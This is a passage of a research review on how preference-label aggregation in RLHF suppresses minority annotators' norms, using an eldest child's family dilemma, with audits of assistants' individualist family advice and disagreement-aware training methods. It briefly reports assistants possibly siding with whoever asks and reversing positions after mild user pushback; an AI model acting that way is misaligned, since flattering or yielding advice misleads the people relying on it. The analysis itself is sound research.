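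More annotators per question make this worse. With 101 voters, A wins about 97% of the time and the gap grows to about 3.4. A developer who pays for more annotators to get a more reliable majority label will therefore erase more of the minority's judgment.

Real reward models show the same effect of majority labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models on MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair of answers. They trained one on the majority labels and the other on every individual label. On pairs where the annotators agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the higher-scored answer a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. The lowest possible figure for the higher-scored answer is 50%.

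Keeping every label made the reward model less confident but did not make it better at identifying contested questions. In both models, the scores of the two answers differed about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

### From 59% of labels to 97% of answers

Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting model. If training reaches its best possible result, the assistant's answers follow a formula that Halpern and colleagues include in their survey:

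π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r_y / λ) / Z

π₀(y) is how often the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is how often the trained assistant gives it. The penalty weight, λ, sets how costly it is to move away from the starting model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers, Z cancels out. The odds of A over B become the starting odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B) / λ).

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and λ is 0.1, the pooled gap of 0.36 multiplies the odds of A by about 38, so the assistant recommends taking the job about 97% of the time. Annotators favoured B in 41% of their labels, but a user would see it in about one of every 39 answers.

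With a penalty weight of 1, the same scores would reproduce the annotators' 59% to 41% split exactly. Developers usually choose this weight for reasons unrelated to how many people believe an eldest child should stay.

The starting model also affects how often the trained assistant gives each answer. If it gives A nine times as often as B and annotators split evenly, the reward gap is zero, so the trained assistant still gives A nine times as often. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the starting model can pass on its bias even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In some cases, the trained model gives one answer 100% of the time even though people's preferences are split, which the paper calls preference collapse.

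A developer could defend always giving A. If users have the same preferences as the annotators, an assistant that does this will give a randomly chosen user the answer they prefer 59% of the time. An assistant that picks A or B at random in the annotators' proportions will do so only 52% of the time, because it often gives B to people who prefer A. Copying the annotators' split therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. But if the assistant always gives A, users who prefer B never get the answer they want.

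### Why the compromise loses

With more than two answers, the combined result depends on how each answer fares against all the others. Hidden context is anything that affects the labels but that the reward model never receives, such as an annotator's beliefs about parents. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on such labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another candidate.

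The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues also cover uneven sampling, which gives more weight to answers that appear more often as opponents.

Training stops adjusting A's score once the average win rate that the scores predict for A equals A's actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that wins more often ends up with the higher score.

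A third option, Answer C, settles the parents' care before the child decides about the job. Suppose 70% of annotators rank the answers A, C, B and 30% rank them B, C, A. Each annotator gets a utility of 1 from their favourite, 0.8 from their second choice and 0 from their last, and always chooses the answer they rank higher.

| Answer | Borda count | Fitted score | Utility to the 70% | Utility to the 30% | Average utility |
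|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job | 0.7 | 0.58 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C: settle care first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B: stay | 0.3 | −0.58 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

A beats each of the others in 70% of comparisons, so it gets the highest score. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the assistant gives A more than 99% of the time. Yet C has a higher average utility than A, because switching from A to C would lose each member of the majority only 0.2 and gain each member of the minority 0.8.

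The labels don't show this. If C were worth 0.6 to everyone instead of 0.8, every label would stay the same, but A would have the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

The Borda count can favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. Suppose 55% of annotators rank the answers A, C, B, 25% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, B, A. A beats each of the others head to head with 55%, but C has a Borda count of 0.60 and A only 0.55, because C beats B by a much wider margin than A does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a failure of the rule, since the rule can reject an answer that would win every direct contest. Someone who cares about minorities may see it as an advantage. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule tends to reward answers that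 no group strongly opposes, and that critics think it favours bland ones.

However, C can lose without any annotator changing their mind. If the candidates include four wordings of A instead of one, A's count becomes 0.52 and C's falls to 0.51. Language models often write several near-copies of one answer, and the survey describes a proof that standard reward learning is sensitive to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. With the two original rankings and groups of 60% and 40%, A wins if everyone is honest. If the 40% pretend that C is their favourite, C wins with 0.70 to A's 0.60. The 40% get an acceptable answer, but the dataset no longer shows that staying was anyone's favourite.

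Actual reward models use one set of parameters to score every answer to every prompt, so they cannot set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, a simple kind of reward model can score one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. This happens when labels on different comparisons shift the shared parameters in the wrong direction. The proof does not show that such cases are common, but it means that a reward model is not guaranteed to preserve even a unanimous judgment about parents.

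### How far training can depart from average welfare

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any assistant could achieve to the trained assistant's average utility. A distortion of 1 means no loss. They assume that each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula, but with personal utilities between 0 and 1 in place of the shared scores. They multiply the difference between the two utilities by a number k, and a larger k makes annotators more likely to choose the option with the higher utility. When k is 5, someone who gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0 chooses A more than 99% of the time.

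The proof relies on a small group with a strong preference. Suppose 20% of annotators think leaving would betray the parents, and give B a utility of 1 and A a utility of 0. The other 80% only slightly prefer A, and give it 0.1 and B 0. With k at 5, the small group almost always chooses B, while the large group chooses A only 62% of the time, so the labels split almost evenly. B's average utility is 2.5 times A's (0.2 versus 0.08), but a developer looking at the labels would see no clear preference for either.

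The loss arises because the formula levels off. Once an annotator almost always chooses B, caring even more hardly changes their labels. Gölz and colleagues use this to show that, with k at 5 and many candidate answers, no training method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. They also prove an upper limit of about 6.4 for standard reward learning without a penalty.

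Adding the penalty can make standard training much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially with k, when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model rarely gives. Suppose annotators mostly compare A with C and B with C. The reward model fits those comparisons closely but may score A and B in the wrong order. If the penalty keeps C rare, the assistant must choose between A and B using those scores. Developers often collect labels on answers from the model they are training, which would avoid the most extreme mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be in that case. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as reward learning.

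These are worst cases for a single prompt, not estimates of what any real assistant loses. They also concern the average over everyone, which can look acceptable while one group gets nothing. In the example with three answers, always giving A yields an average of 0.7 out of a possible 0.8, a distortion of only 1.14. The 30% who believe the child should stay get 0, although another answer would give them 1.

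In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out that Nash learning, a method that works from win rates between answers, has the best possible guarantee for the whole population, but that this guarantee does not extend to subgroups. They tested the method with people's ratings of four coffees and found that the best single mix of coffees for the worst-served group would have given that group 1.28 times the utility it got. People presumably disagree more strongly about parents than about coffee.

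### Labels lost before anyone combines them

Before training a reward model, developers often discard pairs on which annotators disagree, because they regard disagreement as a sign of poor quality. Zhang and colleagues note that the original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement.

Suppose a developer using the hypothetical 70-to-30 pool keeps a pair only if at least four of five annotators agree. At least four choose A on 32% of such pairs and B on 9%, so the developer discards the remaining 59% or so.

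A gold question has an answer that the developer fixed in advance to catch careless annotators. Like OpenAI's recruitment test, it can also remove people because of their norms. If the developer uses the eldest child's question, with A as the correct answer, and removes everyone who chooses B, this one question cuts the minority from 30% of the pool to about 5%.

The table shows what each treatment does to the same pool, again with a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds.

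| Treatment of the labels | Labels favouring A | Reward gap | A in the assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 59% | 0.36 | 97% |
| Majority vote of five | 67% | 0.69 | 99.9% |
| Remove annotators who fail one gold question | 76% | 1.18 | over 99.99% |
| Keep pairs where at least four of five agree | 77% | 1.21 | over 99.99% |

Coyne opposes such checks when annotators speak for a community or the public. Coyne also recommends using a graded measure rather than a yes-or-no one to learn what a community prefers.

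Dropping ties has a smaller effect. Suppose 36% of annotators choose A, 24% choose B and 40% call it a tie. If the developer counts each tie as half a vote for each answer, as Halpern and colleagues suggest for the Borda count, A gets 56%. If the developer drops the ties, A gets 60%, and the log-odds of A over B rise from 0.24 to 0.41. Dropping ties removes the judgments of annotators who saw merit in both answers. If the difference Peng and Nisbett found between Chinese and American students carries over to labelling, this would remove more Chinese annotators' judgments than American ones.

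Forcing annotators to choose one answer can also hide that they would accept several. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. The 107 prompts covered subjects such as religion, work and language, and three people judged each one. On 79% of prompts, more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three people. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted the pragmatic advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A developer who kept only the most widely accepted answer would have discarded the second one.

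The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The better evidence is that participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. If annotators felt the same about the eldest child, many who marked A as better than C would also have been content with C, but their labels would still count against it.

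### Cases in which a label hid a group's judgment

None of the documented cases concerns family advice. The clearest comes from *DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar), for which three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabelled an existing set of 1,095 short chatbot dialogues. Western annotators and automatic classifiers had originally labelled 501 of the dialogues unsafe. After the relabelling, the number rose to 959.

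The rule for combining the new labels accounts for part of the increase. A dialogue was labeled unsafe if at least three of its six votes were for unsafe, so ties counted as unsafe. Classifiers had also produced most of the original labels in two of the five categories, so the comparison there is partly between people and software. In the other three categories, the number of dialogues labeled unsafe still rose from 263 to 513 out of 542.

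The Nigerian and Indian majority labels also correlated more strongly with each other (0.50) than with the original labels (0.33 and 0.22). But six unpaid volunteers cannot represent two countries. The three Nigerians agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so a single Nigerian label for each dialogue also hides a good deal of disagreement.

The part of the study closest to advice is about health. The volunteers objected when the chatbot offered medical suggestions, even when it admitted uncertainty or showed empathy. In one dialogue, the chatbot said it wasn't sure whether a patient needed steroids, but then warned about blood pressure. Some annotators might want a similar warning against telling an eldest child what to do, but the study did not ask about that.

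The original project had no Nigerian or Indian group. Recruiting a few people from each country would have changed little if the developer had then taken a majority vote, because the other annotators would have outvoted them. GPT-4o, the AI model that Ajayi and colleagues tested in early 2025, would not have supplied the missing judgments either, since its labels matched the original ones better than the new ones.

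In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Fleisig and colleagues argued that when a statement attacks a demographic group that is a minority among the annotators, the majority label may be systematically wrong. According to Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), Fleisig and colleagues also showed that modelling the targeted group's ratings recovers information that the majority label loses.

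Something similar could happen with family questions. In a young pool of annotators, the people with the most experience of caring for ageing parents may be a small minority, although they aren't a demographic group in the usual sense.

Muhumuza and colleagues examined HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labeled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. A language model trained on the majority labels matched the majority on 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they disagreed. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because one different annotator could have changed the majority label on many of the disputed posts. More worryingly, when the model was wrong about a post that annotators had split between hateful and offensive, it still gave its answer an average probability of 71%.

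The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, their highlights overlapped by more than half, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they read the post in the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. Because each post had only three annotators and there was no record of their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell whether the dissenters shared a culture.

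In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had demographic records and worked with the DICES safety ratings. They built a small model of each annotator's implicit rules from that person's labels. Demographic groups differed systematically in which harms they treated as most serious, and a majority label would have hidden some of their views. This probably happens mainly on the roughly 10% of items in the safety datasets on which cultures reached different verdicts.

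### When combining labels removes error

Majority voting often removes mistakes too, which is an argument for using it. Suppose Answer A claims that the parents could join the child abroad on a family visa, and each annotator has a 70% chance of judging the claim correctly. A majority of five will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always. The arithmetic is the same as in the vote on A and B, except that the judgments removed here are errors.

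Majority voting works only if there is a correct answer, annotators are right more often than wrong, and their mistakes are largely independent. When most annotators share a mistake, voting makes it more common in the final labels. If 60% of annotators wrongly believe that any foreign worker can bring their parents, a majority in a group of five will endorse the mistake about 68% of the time.

According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, reward learning in matters of preference ranks answers by average utility if each person's departures from the average are random, independent from one answer to the next, and spread in the same way for every answer. Errors from tiredness or a slip of the mouse may roughly meet these conditions, but the effect of a belief in family obligation does not, because it raises the same person's utility for answer B and lowers it for answer A.

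The developer usually can't tell which situation applies from the pooled labels. A 59% rate for A could come from the divided pool or from one where every annotator has the same slight preference for A. Asking each annotator the same question twice would help. If the two answers were independent given the annotator's view, they would match 72% of the time in the divided pool and 52% in the uniform one. More generally, Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator can reveal the mix of preferences under fairly mild conditions, while one cannot.

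Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement that majority voting treats alike. If annotators misunderstood the task, the developer should improve training and checks. If the instructions were unclear, the developer should rewrite them. If annotators hold different values, people have to deliberate about whose views to include. Unclear instructions can also conceal a difference in values. In the eldest child's case, a developer who changes "choose the better answer" to "choose the answer that is better for the user" makes the task clearer but also decides that the parents' interests count for less.

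Removing inconsistent annotators can change the majority verdict even in small votes. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators to judge harmful requests. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

The minority may also be the people who have noticed a mistake. González Barman and colleagues give the example of the coronavirus pandemic, when people outside medicine, such as managers of retirement homes, helped expose an excessive focus on health and questionable assumptions in the models. If one annotator in five has arranged care for a parent from abroad and knows that Answer A underestimates the cost, a majority vote will usually discard the best-informed annotator's label.

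## What trained models advise about families

If training has removed a minority's judgment, this should show in assistants' advice. Several of the studies that have tested assistants on family conflicts and other personal dilemmas found that they favour individual choice. It is much harder to establish how far annotators' labels caused this.

### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata's April 2026 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most direct test of family advice so far. Nine of its ten dilemmas involve the user's family. In one, a student is failing a degree their parents borrowed money to pay for. In another, the user feels nothing for the person their family wants them to marry. The tenth is about an employee who is sure a manager's decision will do harm.

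For nine countries, Jeripity Venkata put each dilemma to the models in three ways: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with the same sentence. The American version was in English and named no country. This produced 840 answers.

Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, rescaled to run from 1 to 5. On average, the answers scored 0.76 points above the survey average. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

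The table gives the results by country. The figures come from the audit's published averages, so a few differ in the last digits from those in the audit's text.

| Country | Score of the advice | Survey benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
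| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata reports that the gap was largest for Nigeria and India, but by the audit's own averages, the gaps for Russia, China and Brazil were all larger than India's. Indian users got the least individualist advice, with a score close to the midpoint of 3.

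Everywhere else, the advice scored between 3.65 and 4.23, while the benchmarks ranged from 2.05 to 4.11, so the gaps differ mostly because the benchmarks do. Japan has the only negative gap because it has the highest benchmark. The advice to Japanese users scored almost the same as the advice to Chinese and Mexican users. Jeripity Venkata instead suggests that the models treated Japanese users as more group-oriented than they are because the training text contains outdated stereotypes.

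The gap was largest for a woman whose husband and both families wanted her to give up her career after marrying (1.85), followed by the arranged marriage (1.78) and an unhappy marriage with young children (1.44). Eight dilemmas, including the eldest child's, had a clear individualist gap. Only the dilemma about the manager had a clearly negative gap (−0.26), where the models tended to advise caution even though the employee was sure of a better plan.

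### What the survey benchmark measures

Subtracting a survey average from a judge's score makes sense only if both measure the same thing on the same scale, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

The audit lists its survey questions by number and describes them as covering obedience, gender roles, divorce, authority and religion. Most of these descriptions do not match the World Values Survey questionnaire. Q31, the benchmark for the eldest child's question, asks whether men make better business executives than women. Q75, the benchmark for the woman's career, asks how much confidence people have in universities. Q45, which the audit uses for both marriage dilemmas, asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and Q71 asks about confidence in the government.

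Jeripity Venkata may have used suitable questions and printed the wrong numbers, but the published figures do not settle the matter. In the American data from the World Values Survey (2024), the average answer to Q71 is about 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4. The audit's formula converts that to 3.56, but its table gives 4.10. The survey's Q38, which asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, would have suited the eldest child's case, but the audit did not use it.

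The scale is also doubtful. A national average can be 1 or 5 only if everyone in the country gives the same extreme answer, yet seven of the audit's 50 national averages are 1.00 or 5.00. These figures probably show where each country stands relative to the others. A benchmark of 5 would then mean that the country is among the most individualist on that question, while a judge's 5 means that the advice is strongly individualist.

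The American result gives a rough idea of how much this could matter, because the models scored 0.65 above the American benchmark too. The models may really be more individualist than Americans, but if the 0.65 reflects only a mismatch between the scales, subtracting it reduces India's gap to 0.17 and makes the gaps for South Korea and Mexico negative. Nigeria's gap would still be about 1.2.

The judges add further uncertainty. Their scores correlated at 0.575, so each judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. Averaging over many answers reduces random error but not any bias the judges share, and the correlation can't show whether both score too high. No person checked the scores. The 840 answers also come from only ten dilemmas, so they are far from independent. Jeripity Venkata allowed for this in a separate analysis, and the individualist gap remained.

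The finding about family advice least affected by these problems is that the models gave clearly individualist advice about marriage and roughly balanced advice about work. Adding the benchmarks back gives average advice scores of about 4.3 for the woman's career and 4.2 for the arranged marriage, but only 3.1 for the manager. These averages do not depend on the survey.

The models' advice may be individualist partly because they side with the user. In most of the dilemmas, the person asking is the one who wants more freedom, so an assistant that agreed with its users would look individualist. This can't be the whole explanation, since the models told the employee to be careful. A useful test would be to have the ageing parents ask whether they may expect their eldest child to stay.

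Even a perfect benchmark would not show what advice a particular person wants. If half of a country's people scored 1 and the other half 5, an answer scoring 3 would match the national average but might satisfy nobody. People who ask an AI whether to leave home may differ from the average resident, and someone who believes in family duty may still want to hear the case against it. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the audit measures how models behave, not what users want. Researchers would have to ask people in each country to compare the answers to learn which they prefer.

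### Local customs and personal preferences

*Whose Norms?* introduces PACT, a test in which a model chooses between following a local custom and allowing a personal preference. Many of the scenarios concern etiquette, such as how much to tip in an American restaurant or whether to clear one's plate at a family dinner in Ukraine. Much less is at stake in these scenarios than in the eldest child's decision, and the test does not let models propose a compromise like Answer C.

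The models differed greatly. Llama-3.1-8B allowed the personal preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral-7B almost always chose the custom, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. So the individualism found in Jeripity Venkata's audit may not extend to all models or to minor questions of manners. On average, the models held people to local custom more in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western and Latin American ones.

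The 200 people in the human part of the study said both what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. Participants in Brazil and India were more willing to follow a preference themselves than they thought was appropriate, while those in the United States and South Africa were slightly less willing. The differences were modest, but an annotator's label could depend on whether they take the instructions to be about what they would do or about what is appropriate.

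Participants agreed with each other least when they judged scenarios set in their own country. One explanation is that people know the exceptions to their own customs but not to foreign ones. A developer who asked Americans what Indian families expect might therefore get more uniform answers than one who asked Indians. A model that treats Indian customs as fixed misses these exceptions, as a poorly informed outsider would.

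The models were also poor at predicting which scenarios divide people. The study had each model answer as people of different backgrounds, then tested whether its answers varied most on the scenarios where human answers varied most. The best correlation, for GPT-5.4-mini, was 0.24, or about 6% of the variation. Even so, several models often picked the majority's choice. An assistant could give the most popular answer to the eldest child's question without indicating that many people would reject it.

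### When people disagree about an everyday dilemma

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in dilemmas closer to family advice. Its dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but had two children and refused. Some commenters answered that family comes first, and others that the children had the stronger claim.

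The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts to make models less likely to recall the original discussion, and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgments each. They asked ten models for a verdict on each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the share of each verdict between models and people.

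The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' split differed from the human split by about 34 percentage points, so if people split 50 to 50, the model would split about 84 to 16. This resembles what happens when training turns a modest majority among annotators into a much more consistent preference, although the study did not examine how the models were trained.

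The evidence is less clear on which way the models lean. In a preprint of the same study, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) wrote that models usually called the user's behaviour acceptable, which would fit the idea that they side with the person asking. But the preprint reports that 63% of human comments found the behaviour acceptable, while the published version reports that 63% found it wrong.

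People and models also gave different reasons. Autonomy was the most common value in both, but it made up 22.3% of the values in the models' reasons and 5.5% of those in people's. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their total, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Some of this difference may come from phrasing, since thousands of commenters will word their reasons in more ways than ten models do. The commenters were also all users of one English-language forum, so the study can't show whose cultural norms the models neglect.

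Work on care for ageing parents is at an earlier stage. *LLMs Create Fragmented and Contradictory Moral Orders in Eldercare*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini advised imaginary Chinese users about the same eldercare dilemmas. The users differed in gender, age, education, siblings, and whether they came from the city or the countryside, and they disagreed with the model's first answer. The model reversed its position for some users after mild disagreement but kept it for others. The abstract calls the findings preliminary and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen.

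Some users want help meeting an obligation they already accept. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on this with simulated conversations set in ten East and Southeast Asian countries. In one, a young woman in Singapore works night shifts and has to arrange mourning rites for her mother in a small flat. The assistant has to learn what matters to her over several messages and suggest, for example, which relatives could take over parts of the ceremony.

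Across 18 models, the answers averaged 3.73 out of 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and 81% of conversations avoided every taboo and safety problem on the researchers' lists. GPT-5 mini scored highest, but it also simulated the user and judged the results. To check its judgments, 42 people from the relevant regions rated 1,250 separate conversations, and GPT-5 mini's ratings were within a point of theirs 90% of the time. The study covers practical matters from food to housing and mostly measures whether the help is competent, so a model could score well and still tell the eldest child to leave.

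### What could cause individualist advice

A model's individualist advice could come from its training text, its developer's written principles, the preference labels, or the language of the user's question. Jeripity Venkata suspects that both English-language self-help writing and annotators contribute, but tested neither.

The language of the question seems to matter least. When users named their country, asking in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. These shifts are small compared with the average gap of 0.76, and some may come from the machine translation of the questions.

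Before developers tune a model to answer questions, they pretrain it to predict large amounts of text, from which it could easily learn that advice columns favour independence. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from online debates. Where the American and Chinese models disagreed, they tended to differ in the same direction as people in the two countries, and changing the language of the question did not remove the pattern. But American and Chinese developers use different annotators and instructions as well as different text, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

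Training a model on more text from a culture may not be enough to change its values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) examined AceGPT-7B, a model further trained on Arabic text, and found that its survey answers had not moved towards Arab values. This evidence is limited to one small model, which refused to answer a question needed to place its values properly.

Written principles are the easiest cause to inspect. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic's first constitution for Claude drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules from DeepMind. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) reproduces some of the principles. Under one, the judging model should prefer the answer that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", and under another, the answer least likely to offend a non-Western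 cultural tradition. On the eldest child's question, the first might lead it to choose Answer A and the second Answer B.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, argues that instructing a model to choose the most tolerant answer pushes it to extremes, because the instruction has no natural stopping point. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen because countries disagree about them. Its answers were most similar to Germany's, but on 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, they fell outside the range of all 90 national averages. Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for advice. Claude gave a clear instruction in 80% of its answers about gender and family, compared with 30% overall. However, the gender and family questions were mostly about the roles of men and women, not what children owe their parents.

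This is suggestive, but Pourdavood could not compare Claude with a version trained without the constitution, and acknowledges that pretraining and human feedback may have contributed. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, GPT-5.4 was as individualist as Claude, so the effect doesn't require Anthropic's principles. Anthropic has since adopted a constitution that relies more on judgment than on fixed rules.

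The two studies reached different results on whether Claude adapts to a user's country. Pourdavood found that naming a country barely changed the position behind the advice. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, answers in English across all three models scored 4.23 on average when the user named no country and 3.71 when they named one. The studies differed in both their topics and how they judged answers. Jeripity Venkata told the judges which country the user came from, and they may have scored the same words as more collectivist for an Indian user than for an American. Pourdavood's judge saw only the survey question and the answer.

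### Comparing models before and after tuning

A base model has only been pretrained. If it gives balanced advice and the tuned version gives individualist advice, something in the tuning caused the change.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Rozado that fits this pattern for politics. Most chat models leaned left on political questionnaires, while their base versions were close to neutral. Base models are bad at answering questionnaires, though, and near-random answers would also look neutral. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) found a milder version of the pattern in how models link cultures and identities. When choosing between two identities, tuned models picked the culturally related one with a probability of 0.60 to 0.74, compared with 0.51 to 0.55 for base models. The paper concludes that tuning strengthens such tendencies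 but does not introduce them.

The comparison in *Whose Norms?* comes closest to measuring advice. Tuning made Llama much more likely to allow personal preferences and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow local custom. Tuning therefore does not push every model towards individualism. The direction seems to depend on what each developer does, so annotators could have an influence.

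None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the annotators' labels. Tuning usually includes example answers for the model to imitate as well as preference labels, and developers may add written principles and labels generated by other models. Any of these could have moved Llama one way and Mistral the other.

There is better evidence that labels can change a model's values. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, labels from simulated annotators made models clearly more traditional when the candidate answers were varied. But that experiment can't show whether real annotators helped give existing models their secular, self-expressive lean.

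### An experiment that would isolate the annotators

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) provides an experimental template. The researchers first taught base models to follow instructions, using examples chosen to be neutral about values. They then used direct preference optimisation to train separate copies, each on 4,000 preference pairs that favoured one value. They selected these pairs from existing datasets, so the experiment tested the effect of a value rather than the effect of a group of people.

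To study family norms, a researcher could recruit annotators and measure their beliefs with cases such as the shop, the curious neighbour and the dialysis trips. All the annotators would then label the same pairs of answers to several thousand family questions. The pairs would have to include answers like B, and the two answers in each pair would have to match in length and warmth. The researcher would train one copy of the model on labels from annotators who believe strongly in family obligation and another on labels from those who don't, keeping everything else the same. Both copies would then advise on family conflicts that were not in their training data.

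The table shows which comparisons would separate the possible causes.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Copies trained on labels from annotators with strong and weak family obligation | The effect of the annotators' norms |
| Copies trained on labels from two randomly chosen groups of annotators | How much copies differ by chance |
| A copy before and after training on everyone's labels | The effect of the labels as a whole |
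| Copies trained with and without written principles, on the same labels | The effect of the principles |
| Two base models with different pretraining text, tuned on the same labels | The effect of the pretraining text |
| One copy answering the same question in several languages | The effect of the prompt language |

The difference between the strong-obligation and weak-obligation copies would count as an effect of norms only if it were clearly larger than the difference between the random groups. Annotators from both the strong-obligation and weak-obligation groups should judge the advice without knowing which copy wrote it, so that the study does not rely on model judges as the audit did. The researcher should also repeat the training several times, since two runs on identical labels can produce somewhat different models.

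Such an experiment would show how strongly annotators' norms can shape family advice. To learn how much those norms shaped Claude's or GPT's advice, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with the companies' own labels and training methods, which outsiders don't have.

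## Training methods that preserve disagreement

Standard preference training reduces annotators' judgments to one score per answer. Disagreement-aware learning instead trains on the spread of those judgments. Researchers have mostly tested it on tasks such as detecting irony or hate speech, and apparently never on labels about family conflicts. The closest work covers emotional support for people whose distress often involves their families.

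The methods differ in what they keep.

| What the method keeps | Input | Training objective | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution of labels | All labels on each item | Predict the share of annotators who gave each label | Shares, such as 70% for A and 30% for B |
| Each annotator's judgments | Labels linked to an identifier for each annotator | Predict each annotator's own label | One predicted label per annotator |
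| A chosen panel | The same, plus annotators' backgrounds | Predict each annotator's own label | The verdict of a panel that the developer specifies |
| A spread of rewards | Ordinary preference labels | Explain the labels with a range of scores for each answer | An average score and a spread |
| Group rewards | Preference labels sorted by group | Raise the reward of the worst-off group | One assistant for everyone |
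| Individual preferences | A user's past choices or stated values | Predict choices from that information | Answers that vary by user |

### Predicting how annotators will divide

A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each label. In one item from a sarcasm dataset, Steve says "hi!" and the other person replies "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. The soft label is 50% for 1, 25% for 2 and 25% for 3, while a developer who kept only the most common rating would record a 1.

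The usual training error for an item is:

error = −Σ q_k ln p_k

Here q_k is the share of annotators who gave label k, and p_k is the probability that the model predicts for it. The error is smallest when the predictions match the shares. If 70% of annotators choose A, a model that predicts 70% has an error of 0.61, while one that predicts 99% has an error of 1.39. In an early version of this method from 2021, Fornaciari and colleagues had a model predict soft labels as a side task while it learned the majority label.

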